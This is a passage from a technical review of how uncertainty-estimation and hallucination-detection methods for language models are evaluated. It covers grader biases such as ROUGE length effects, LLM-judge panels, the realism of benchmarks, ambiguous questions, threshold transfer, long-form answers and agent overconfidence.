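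When the reference answer is one word, the grader partly measures brevity. An answer of L words that contains the reference has an F1 of 2/(L + 1), so correct answers longer than five words fail at a threshold of 0.3, and those longer than three words fail at 0.5.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that a widely used implementation of BLEU, an overlap measure designed for translation, returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most references in the question sets they examined have one or two words.

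### Random errors and shared errors

A grader that makes mistakes need not spoil a comparison of methods. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when it does. Let A be the AUROC that perfect marks would give, r the share of answers marked right that really are right, and w the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the method's confidence, both among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Their formula then simplifies to:

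measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(r + w − 1)

If r and w are both 0.9, the last factor is 0.8. A method with a true AUROC of 0.9 then scores 0.82, and one with 0.7 scores 0.66. Both scores are too low, but the better method still ranks higher. The expected ranking is correct for any grader whose r and w add up to more than 1, although chance can still reverse the order of two similar methods in a small test.

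The formula fails when the grader's mistakes correlate with the method's confidence. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which four are correct and four are long. Two of the correct answers are long, and an overlap grader marks both wrong. One uncertainty method perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, while another only counts words and gives short answers high confidence.

| Answers | Truth | Grader's mark | Perfect detector | Word counter |
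|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short | right | right | high | high |
| 2 long | right | wrong | high | low |
| 2 short | wrong | wrong | low | high |
| 2 long | wrong | wrong | low | low |

The perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and the word counter 0.5 when the answers are marked correctly, but both have 0.83 with the grader's marks. If the grader had instead marked one short and one long correct answer as wrong, it would have made the same number of mistakes, but the detector would have scored 0.83 and the word counter 0.5.

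The overlap-based benchmark rates the two methods as equals, but the choice between them matters to a company that has a person check its low-confidence answers. With the perfect detector, the checker gets the four wrong answers. With the word counter, the checker spends time on two right answers while two wrong ones reach customers.

Length is a likely source of such shared errors because many uncertainty methods depend on it. An answer's probability, for example, shrinks as the answer gets longer. Santilli and colleagues measured rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Answer length had a correlation of −0.9 with the answer's probability and between −0.5 and −0.7 with the ROUGE-L marks, depending on the threshold. Its correlation with marks given by a language model was about zero.

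A method can also learn a grader's bias during training. Santilli and colleagues trained two probes on the same model activations, one with labels from ROUGE-L and one with labels from a language model. The ROUGE-trained probe's confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while the other probe's confidence had no correlation with it. If ROUGE-L also grades the test, the first probe scores higher because it has learned ROUGE-L's bias toward short answers.

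### What happened to plain length

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by keeping the answers and the uncertainty methods fixed and changing only the grader. They used four question sets, four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and seven graders, some of them at several thresholds. They compared six uncertainty methods in the first version of the paper and added two forms of semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, in the published version.

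The comparison also included two controls that used only an answer's length, in tokens or characters. These controls were competitive with the real methods when graders measured word overlap with a reference answer or compared numerical representations of the two texts, but they came last when language models did the grading.

To find out which graders were reliable, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers drawn at random from three of the question sets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

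| Grader | Kappa with the human annotators |
|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 0.83–0.86 |
| Language model given a grading prompt | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to compare statements | 0.82–0.87 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |

The prompt helps explain the zero. Santilli and colleagues asked the models for a complete sentence, and hardly any sentence reaches an F1 of 0.5 against a reference of one or two words, so the grader gave nearly every answer the same mark.

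Tuning the threshold helps only on the data used to tune it. On TriviaQA, a threshold of 0.1 gave a kappa of at least 0.41, while 0.3 gave less than 0.1. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, a threshold of 0.3 gave a kappa of at least 0.38, while 0.1 gave at most 0.13.

ROUGE-L recall does better because it measures whether the reference's words appear in the answer, regardless of the answer's length. However, an answer that lists five cities would pass if one of them were correct.

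### How far the scores fell

Janiak and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three question sets with 3,610 to 4,150 questions each. They marked every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that received the question, the reference and the answer. Refusals counted as wrong. These are their AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open:

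| Method | What it measures | ROUGE-L marks | GPT-4o mini marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | How many dimensions the model's activations effectively fill | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | How widely activations vary across sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | Average improbability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How widely sampled answers vary in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
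| Length-normalized entropy | Average improbability of sampled answers, corrected for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | Spread of activations within one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Under ROUGE-L, answer length beats every real method and semantic entropy comes fifth. Under GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy comes first and answer length fifth.

Janiak and colleagues describe perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower value. Measured from the original value, the fall is 31%. The advantage over the chance level of 0.5 is more telling, and it dropped by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

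This is also the most extreme case for perplexity in their tests. Mistral tended to give long answers even though the prompt asked for brevity. Only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% under GPT-4o mini, so at least four fifths of the answers that passed under GPT-4o mini must have failed under ROUGE-L. For Llama, the grader made less difference to perplexity's score, which averaged 0.715 over the three question sets under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under GPT-4o mini. When Janiak and colleagues added five example short answers to the prompt, Llama's two averages were almost identical, but perplexity's score for Mistral still fell on NQ-Open, from 0.804 to 0.632.

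Grading with ROUGE can mislead researchers while they are still developing a method. Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank as a possible new detector, and its score of 0.925 on Mistral looked like a success. With the better grader, its results were inconsistent across models and question sets, and they now present eRank as an example of this problem. In another experiment, they repeated sentences within the model's answers, which leaves the facts unchanged. On NQ-Open, an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L rose to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

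Semantic entropy's scores fell less than those of most detectors when GPT-4o mini replaced word overlap as the grader. The method groups sampled answers (ten in this study) by meaning and computes the entropy of the distribution over the groups. With no examples in the prompt, its AUROC averaged over the three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 on Llama. Its averages under GPT-4o mini were the highest of any detector for each model in that setting.

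When the grader changed, semantic entropy's PR-AUC (the area under the precision–recall curve) on Mistral's TriviaQA answers fell from 0.808 to 0.510, but its lead over a random detector grew from about 0.10 to 0.16. A random detector's PR-AUC equals the share of answers graded as wrong, which fell from 71% to 35%. Semantic entropy's AUROC on the same answers barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.707.

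Length also carries some information about correctness. Under GPT-4o mini's marks, wrong answers still tended to be longer. With the five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under language-model graders. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since a long answer may be a stronger sign of error when the model was asked to be as brief as possible than when it was asked for a full sentence. A correlation with length doesn't prove that a method is useless, and reliable marks are needed to determine how much of its score is real.

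The human check in this study is weaker evidence than Santilli and colleagues' check. Three annotators marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and agreement with them was 0.723 for GPT-4o mini and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues chose these answers to include cases where the two graders disagreed. That is a sensible way to study ROUGE's failures, but it probably makes ROUGE look worse than a random sample would. Santilli and colleagues drew their answers at random and also found poor agreement, so the case against ROUGE does not depend on this check.

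### Why poor graders hurt good methods most

Few papers check their graders. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation published between 2020 and March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Only six (9%) used human labels, while 26 used language models as graders and 19 used overlap measures. Ilia and Aziz could not identify the grader in seven papers. Of the 61 papers without human labels, 14 compared their automated grades with human ones.

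Ilia and Aziz then collected human marks for 100 answers from each of four open models on each of three groups of questions. They ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC using the human marks, and again using the marks of many automated graders. They sorted the graders into good, medium and bad by how well each reproduced the human marks.

The method that was best by human marks ranked between first and third on average with good graders, but its average rank with bad graders was between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the twelve combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions, the best method was to ask the model whether its answer was true and use the probability of "true" as the score. Its AUROC was 0.79 with human marks but averaged 0.42 with bad graders, which is worse than chance. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers was the worst method by human marks, with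 an AUROC of 0.67, but it averaged 0.96 with bad graders and usually ranked first.

Santilli and colleagues' formula shows part of the reason. Random mistakes shrink the distance between a method's AUROC and 0.5 by a fixed proportion, so the methods furthest above 0.5 lose the most. With r and w at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.9 drops by 0.08, one of 0.6 drops by 0.02, and one of 0.5 doesn't change.

Grading mistakes lower the AUROC of an informative method more than that of an uninformative one. An informative method gives high confidence to nearly all the right answers, so when the grader wrongly fails one, that high confidence counts as an error in AUROC. An uninformative method gives some right answers high confidence and others low confidence, so these mistakes gain it about as many of AUROC's pairwise comparisons as they lose it. In an example by Ilia and Aziz with six answers and a fixed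 threshold, the grader's mistakes raise the apparent errors of an informative method from none to three, but those of a poor method only from three to four.

Shrinking by a fixed proportion cannot reverse a ranking, so the reversals must come from shared errors or from chance, which has a considerable effect with 100 answers. The setup also exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because a method initially ranked first can only move down and one ranked last can only move up.

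In three of the twelve combinations, though, the best method stayed near the top even under bad graders, and each time it was based on the answer's token probabilities. Santilli and colleagues had described a possible explanation. An answer with unusual words gets a low probability from the model and shares fewer words with the reference, so the method and an overlap grader both give it a low score. Ilia and Aziz did not test this explanation.

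They found that a grader's overall quality only roughly predicts its effect on the rankings. Graders that matched the human marks about equally well could still rank the uncertainty methods quite differently, because they made mistakes on different answers. On Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 came close to the language-model graders in overall quality. But its mistakes seemed to hurt the model's stated confidence more, while those of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, seemed to hurt answer probability more.

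### Language models and panels as graders

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as graders, and the evidence supports this for short factual answers. Their grader agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, and its scores were unrelated to answer length.

Grades from a single language model can still vary with the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, or random sampling. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with one grader, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that.

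Researchers can also make their own method look better through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each method and counted how often the method reached the top three. Perplexity rose from a top-three place in 12.5% of the tests to 44.4%, and a method that uses only the answer's least likely token rose from 12.5% to 50%. Even answer length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. A researcher who tries several graders and reports the best result would produce the same effect, perhaps without meaning to.

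They propose a panel of graders that differ in model, prompt and random sampling. Each grader marks all the answers, one computes a separate AUROC from each set of marks, and the final score is the average:

panel score = (1/K) Σ AUROC with the marks of grader k

K is the number of graders. Using four graders cuts the standard deviation roughly in half, and using more than about ten reduces it little further. Each grader only has to reply yes or no, so grading all the experiments cost about 40 dollars. Disagreements among the graders also help identify questions whose reference answer may be faulty or ambiguous.

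Averaging over graders removes the mistakes that differ between them but leaves the ones they share. The risk is greatest when the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence. Suppose a model wrongly treats two names as the same person's. It answers with one name and gives high confidence. When it grades that answer against a reference containing the other name, it marks the answer correct. A confident wrong answer is then counted as right, which raises the AUROC. Santilli and colleagues warn of this inflation but expect it to be limited, because language-model graders make few mistakes.

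Ilia and Aziz's plots hint that a detection method's score can be inflated when a model grades its own answers. When Llama 3.1 8B graded its own TriviaQA answers, the wrong answers it accepted tended to have high length-corrected probability, which inflates the score of that method. The evidence covers one method and 100 answers, so it shows that the problem is plausible, not that it is common. Using a grader from a different model family is an easy precaution, though models trained on similar text may still share some misconceptions.

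Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests, along with writing tasks that have checkable rules, such as using certain words. Most of the language-model graders transferred poorly to the writing tasks, where a text can follow all the rules and have nothing in common with the reference. They failed to reproduce the correct ranking of uncertainty methods. Only the largest models, with a prompt adapted to the task, came closer.

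### Checking the grader inside the evaluation

For free-text answers, Ilia and Aziz recommend having people mark a sample of the answers from the evaluation itself. Reporting that the grader agrees with people on 90% of answers is not enough, because the disagreements may all favour one method. They advise computing each method's AUROC on the sample twice, once with the human marks and once with the grader's, and comparing the two rankings. Passing this check validates the grader only for the methods, models and questions tested, so they consider it risky to cite an earlier paper that validated the same grader elsewhere.

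Human marks are also limited by annotator disagreement and sample size. Two annotators in Ilia and Aziz's study reached a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on ambiguous questions, where it is less clear what counts as right. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.8, the 95% interval is roughly ±0.09. A hundred human marks are therefore enough to detect a grader that lowers a method's AUROC by 0.37, as happened with Llama on the ambiguous questions, but not to determine which of two methods is better when their scores differ by 0.02.

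## The question sets used to compare uncertainty methods

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score only describes how a method performed on the benchmark's own questions. A company with a support assistant needs to know how the method will perform on its customers' questions. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examined this gap by reviewing 40 papers that proposed uncertainty methods for language models with the stated aim of helping users. It also checked the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers had used. Seventeen of these test question answering or common sense, and few resemble what people ask a chatbot.

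### Four criteria for a realistic benchmark

Devic and colleagues adopted four criteria that Chaleshtori and colleagues (2024) had drawn up for studies of AI explanations:

1. The benchmark reflects a real task for which someone might want a model's help.
2. Its questions resemble what people would type while doing that task.
3. The task takes people some effort, or they do it badly.
4. A bad decision could cause harm.

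TriviaQA fails the first criterion. Trivia enthusiasts wrote its questions, and Devic and colleagues argue that only quiz contestants, who are not allowed to consult a chatbot, would need the answers. GSM8K fails the third because most users can easily solve its grade-school mathematics problems themselves. Only Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and its offshoot NQ-Open meet the first three criteria, and none of the 22 benchmarks meets the fourth.

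| Property | Count |
|---|---|
| Reflects a real task | 6 of 22 benchmarks |
| Reflects a real task and has realistic questions | 5 of 22 |
| Takes people effort | 9 of 22 |
| Meets all three of these criteria | 2 of 22 |
| Involves possible harm from bad decisions | 0 of 22 |
| Uses multiple choice or a fixed set of labels | 15 of 22 |
| Contains intended ambiguity | 1 of 22 |
| Tested under distribution shift | 10 of 19 papers on trained methods |

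The counts depend on the reviewers' judgments, some of which are strict. The list includes two medical benchmarks, BioASQ and MedMCQA, so a medical subject was not enough to meet the fourth criterion. The third criterion also matters less when software acts on the confidence. A support team could answer most questions without the assistant, but it uses the assistant to save time and still needs to know which drafts are wrong.

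Devic and colleagues compare the benchmarks with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. By their labels, factual question answering accounts for seven of the 22 benchmarks, or about a third, but only 6.3% of WildChat queries. The 6.3% probably understates how often users depend on facts, since someone who asks for a letter to a landlord also needs the law in it to be right, though estimating confidence in a whole letter is a different problem from estimating confidence in a name or a date.

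Multiple choice also reduces disagreement among sampled answers, which some methods use to estimate uncertainty. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) grouped sampled answers to questions about images by meaning. Multiple-choice answers fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, and free-form answers into 5.2 to 5.6. When nearly all the samples give the same option, there is little disagreement to measure. Methods based on token probabilities had an advantage on short answers but not on long ones, where methods based on meaning had the best AUROC, at 0.74.

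### Questions with more than one right answer

AmbigQA, which adds alternative answers to Natural Questions, is the only benchmark with intended ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that AmbigQA's creators found over half of the natural queries ambiguous, and it puts the share in TriviaQA at about 16%. A benchmark of real queries is therefore more realistic, but a single reference answer is less likely to cover every correct answer.

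*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) studies how uncertainty methods are affected when a question has several right answers. Insulin is the only right answer when a model is asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, but there are several right answers when it is asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. A model that names a different drug each time it is asked may be guessing, or it may know the options well.

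To separate the two cases, Tomov and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers, p, with the true probabilities, p*:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + Σ p*(y) ln( p*(y) / p(y) )

The first term is the entropy of the true answers, which is the aleatoric part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth, and they call it the epistemic part. (The earlier formula for several models estimates epistemic uncertainty from their disagreement, without knowing the truth.)

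When there is only one right answer, the first term is zero and the second becomes −ln p(right answer). Varied answers then reliably indicate high epistemic uncertainty. If a model assigns no answer a probability above 25%, the right answer's probability is also at most 25%, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.39. Consistent answers are a less reliable sign of low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can repeat a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens, based on how well the model predicts right answers on average.

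When questions can have several right answers, a model's probabilities alone don't show how much epistemic uncertainty it has. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each. If both are right and equally likely, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only one is right, it is 0.69. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is the same too.

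To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities. They estimated the probabilities from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords, and used a second model to check that the passages stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They produced 468 such questions from the earlier MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and marked the new versions with an asterisk.

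The table gives the range of scores across six models. Each score is the probability that the method assigns more uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the greater epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
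| Trained probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement among models was the best method on TriviaQA for four of the six models, but it was no better than chance on MAQA*. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods did worse than chance, so higher estimated uncertainty tended to go with a better grasp of the answers.

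The drop overstates the practical harm, because this score doesn't measure whether an answer is right. Suppose a model asked for a component of the fire triangle names heat 98% of the time and fuel and oxygen 1% each. Every answer is correct and would satisfy someone who wanted one component, but the model's epistemic uncertainty is 1.9, the same as for a model that gives 15% to the single right answer of a trivia question. Wikipedia counts are also a questionable standard for which of several drugs a patient should take. Still, *MAQA* (2024), an earlier study that used AUROC, also found lower scores on questions with several answers. The decline was larger on its own questions, which have several true answers, than on AmbigQA's, which are unclear but usually call for one. The two kinds also need different responses, since a clarifying question helps when it's unclear which king someone meant,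 but not when a clear question has three correct answers.

### Thresholds that stop working

AUROC can't show whether a tuned threshold still works under distribution shift. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues therefore tested the thresholds of 19 uncertainty methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. For each method, they used 500 labelled questions to find the threshold that flags a target share of the wrong answers, such as 60%. They then applied that threshold to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and measured how far the share of wrong answers it flagged was from the target. The average recall error is the average of this distance over all targets from 0 to 100%.

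These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Tuned on TriviaQA | Tuned on Natural Questions | Tuned on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Token probability, corrected for length | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Trained probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

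With an error of 0.255, a threshold meant to catch 60% of the wrong answers might catch 35% or 85%. At 35%, many more mistakes reach customers, and at 85%, the checkers probably get far more drafts than planned. Only four of the 19 methods had an error below 0.10 in every test: semantic entropy, a weighted form of token probability, and two measures of how much sampled answers differ.

Tuning on grade-school mathematics and testing on trivia is a bigger change than most companies will face, and smaller changes often did no harm. For ten of the 16 methods that Bakman and colleagues could run on GPT-4o mini, tuning on Natural Questions gave a lower error than tuning on TriviaQA itself. But one trained method's error on that model rose from 0.048 when tuned on TriviaQA to 0.125 with Natural Questions and 0.289 with GSM8K. This supports Devic and colleagues' complaint that nearly half the papers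 on trained methods skipped such tests.

Bakman and colleagues also tested the methods with altered prompts. Adding typos or earlier chat messages made little difference to most methods. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation weakened them more, particularly those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. Methods that compare sampled answers were less affected. This matters for support assistants because companies often ask for a confident tone in the standing instructions.

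### Long answers

A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a page of advice can contain nine correct statements and one false one. A single confidence score for the page doesn't help anyone find the false one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods designed for short answers generalize poorly to long ones. In its experiments, scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, and a simple check of whether other sampled answers support a claim did as well as more complex methods, or better.

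Long answers are hard to grade for the same reasons as short ones, and someone also has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided both problems by using programs to generate tasks with exactly one correct long answer. In one task, the model multiplies two matrices and the program checks every number in the result. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that confidence largely failed to separate right from wrong for single items, such as one number, but worked better for whole lines.

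Pooling the items from many answers can hide this failure. Suppose the answer to an easy task has nine right items and one wrong one, all with a confidence of 0.9, and the answer to a hard task has one right item and nine wrong ones, all with a confidence of 0.2. The pooled AUROC is 0.90 because most of the right items come from the easy task. Within each answer, the AUROC is 0.5, so the confidence scores do not help identify which number to check. Amit and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC within each answer.

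They also found that step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but worsened the ranking of right and wrong answers. A company that switches to a reasoning model may see fewer errors but have more trouble finding the ones that remain.

Their tasks are less realistic than Natural Questions, since few people ask a chatbot to multiply matrices. But the grading is exact, and the programs can keep producing new problems, which prevents models from memorizing the test. The poor item-level ranking is good evidence of a weakness in the methods, but the size of that weakness could be quite different on customer emails.

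### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent completes a task in steps, such as looking up an order, checking the refund rules and issuing the refund. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence in each step can be well calibrated without revealing how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per task, gives each 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right, so that its confidence in steps is perfectly calibrated. If the mistakes are independent, it gets all ten steps right in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of tasks. If it instead gets every step wrong in 5% of tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest, 95% of tasks are free of errors.

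Lin and colleagues then measured calibration at checkpoints in tasks of up to 50 steps, using four models. Agents became overconfident late in the task, but averaging across all the checkpoints hid this. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

The number of steps can also distort scores, because multiplying the confidences for all the steps gives a lower number for a longer task, whatever the agent knows. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested for this by replacing the real confidences with random numbers and, separately, by using one divided by the number of steps. The effect of length varied between benchmarks and was small on one, REAL. It makes sense to include such a baseline, as with answer length in tests of hallucination detectors.

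Agents are also badly overconfident about whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded in 22% of tasks. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent knew less beforehand. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. In the study of clarification seeking, GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five benchmarks and three ways of eliciting confidence.

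Despite these results, methods designed for single answers can still be useful for agents. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) adapted three types of method to tasks with tools and several turns, and tested them with five models on four datasets. The methods often remained useful, though unevenly so. Running the task several times and comparing the actions was often the best approach. Among methods that needed little computation, asking the agent to assess its own work was usually the best. Repeated runs are easy in a test environment, but a live agent can't repeat an action with real effects, such as issuing a refund, just to check its consistency.

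### Whether consistency methods miss stable errors

A method scores better on all of these benchmarks if it gives low confidence to wrong answers, and many methods look for disagreement among repeated answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that this approach has a basic flaw. They say mainstream uncertainty methods are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts answers into groups without any information about which group is right.

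The argument is clearest for semantic entropy. If all ten sampled answers are the same wrong one, they form a single group by meaning and the entropy is zero. Ten identical right answers also score zero, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

The same reasoning covers methods that build a graph of similar answers and estimate how many groups it contains. Chen and colleagues also include the probability that a model calls its own answer true. Their evidence is a plot of the model's activations in which high-scoring answers are separated from low-scoring ones. This is weak support because a perfect error detector could produce the same plot. Chen and colleagues exempt plain token probabilities, disagreement among separately trained models, and probes trained on labelled answers.

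Consistency methods can be useful even with this flaw. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answer to those 80 in every sample. Of its 20 errors, ten vary between samples and ten are stable. A consistency method would have an AUROC of 0.75. If checkers review the ten unstable answers, they catch half the errors, and the error rate among the remaining 90 answers is 11%, down from 20% overall. The method cannot help them find the ten stable errors.

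The number of stable errors depends on the model and the questions. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether the samples agreed and whether the model gave the answer's tokens high probability. On TriviaQA, the best consistency method had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan takes this as a sign that the larger models' remaining errors were more often stable. But on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the best consistency method reached 0.67 for Llama and 0.77 to 0.79 for the other two. So these results don't show that consistency always becomes less useful as models improve. All three models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

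The worst results came from 500 questions that have no known answer. The models made up an answer to 88–93% of them, usually with confidence. The best consistency method scored close to chance (between 0.50 and 0.59), and so did token probabilities and outside models asked to judge the answers. The individual scores are imprecise because so few responses were acceptable (36 of Llama's 500), but the failure occurred with every model.

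This supports Chen and colleagues' warning about stable errors but not their explanation that clustering is the cause, because token probabilities, which they exempt, also failed. Labelled data did not solve the problem either. Chauhan trained a probe on Llama's final-layer activations with TriviaQA labels, and it scored 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. A probe on an earlier layer scored 0.63, so the activations contain some information that the model's answers don't show.

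Another remedy is to compare answers from different models, because they may not share the same mistake. *Uncovering Confident Failures* adds disagreement among a few models of similar size to the usual check of one model's consistency. The results in Tomov and colleagues' table are encouraging for this approach on TriviaQA but not on ambiguous questions.

Chen and colleagues also report that uncertainty methods rarely flag the same questions. They took the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, between 8% and 22% of the questions flagged by either were flagged by both, compared with about 5% for two random selections. This comes from one model and one dataset. It shows that the choice of method matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods all do the same thing. The differences can also be useful. Bakman and colleagues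 used 100 questions to put the scores of all their methods for GPT-4o mini on a common scale, then averaged the scores. On TriviaQA, the average scored 0.83 on a measure of ranking that runs from 0 for random to 1 for perfect, compared with 0.77 for the best single method.

Some researchers would reply that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so a method is right to report high confidence when the model firmly believes something false. Chen and colleagues answer that such a report is of little use to someone trying to avoid mistakes, which is convincing for a support assistant. They add that researchers already expect uncertainty to track truth, since AUROC is computed from correctness labels. But this weakens their own complaint that evaluation is confined to the model, at least where the labels are reliable.

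They propose fixing the false alarm rate below 0.1% of right answers and measuring how many errors a method still catches. This doesn't suit the company well, because a false alarm costs it only 1 euro. Measuring such a low rate also takes thousands of right answers. The measure counts all missed errors equally, whether the method gave them moderate confidence or the highest. Their suggestion to examine the most confident answers separately is more relevant to the problem of stable errors.

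### The case for simple benchmarks

Researchers have good reasons to use TriviaQA and GSM8K. The questions are free, many earlier papers provide results for comparison, and researchers can test a new method on thousands of questions in a day. One defence that Devic and colleagues consider is that the field is young and needs simple tests before it attempts complex ones. They reply that early habits can set a field's direction. They cite research on AI explanations, which began with technical measures and turned to human users only after studies showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse.

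The example shows that the risk is real, but the simple benchmarks used in early work are still good at ruling methods out. If a method can't separate right answers from wrong ones on questions with one clear answer, it is unlikely to succeed on harder questions. Chen and colleagues themselves want every method to pass tests in mathematics or programming first. Tomov and colleagues' proofs also begin with the case of one right answer, and without it the effect of ambiguity would be hard to see. But success on such a test is not evidence that a method will work in a workplace.

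Another objection to realistic evaluation is that it costs too much and would slow progress. Devic and colleagues answer that deploying a method that doesn't work costs more in the end, and give the example of a hospital alarm that lost its users' trust. This is true for society but less persuasive to a research group, which pays for the evaluation but not for the failed deployment. A better answer is that several of their recommendations cost little. Studies with human participants are expensive, but testing on AmbigQA, or with a threshold tuned on another dataset, needs only another download and more computing time, so cost doesn't justify leaving those tests out.

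### Choosing a test set for a support assistant

Suppose the company with the support assistant sells three internet plans and wants to choose an uncertainty method. It could use public benchmarks, its own records or both.

| Test set | What the company can learn from it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Whether a method works at all on short answers | Quiz questions, mostly with one answer |
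| AmbigQA | How a method handles unclear questions | General knowledge instead of the company's products |
| τ²-bench, a set of simulated service conversations | How a method handles tools and several turns | Simulated customers |
| Its own past questions | Which method to use, and with what threshold | Staff must label the answers |

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that τ²-bench is also limited because it grades whole conversations but not individual turns. Researchers can use it to test whether low confidence is associated with failed conversations, but not whether the low confidence appeared before the mistake, such as a wrong refund.

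The public sets can narrow the choice to three or four methods. The final comparison should use the company's own questions, because the form of the answer can affect which methods are suitable. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a separate benchmark for software that grades students' work in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*. The software chooses from a short ordered list of grades, and explanations of right and wrong grades use much the same words, so meaning-based uncertainty measures designed for open questions may not work.

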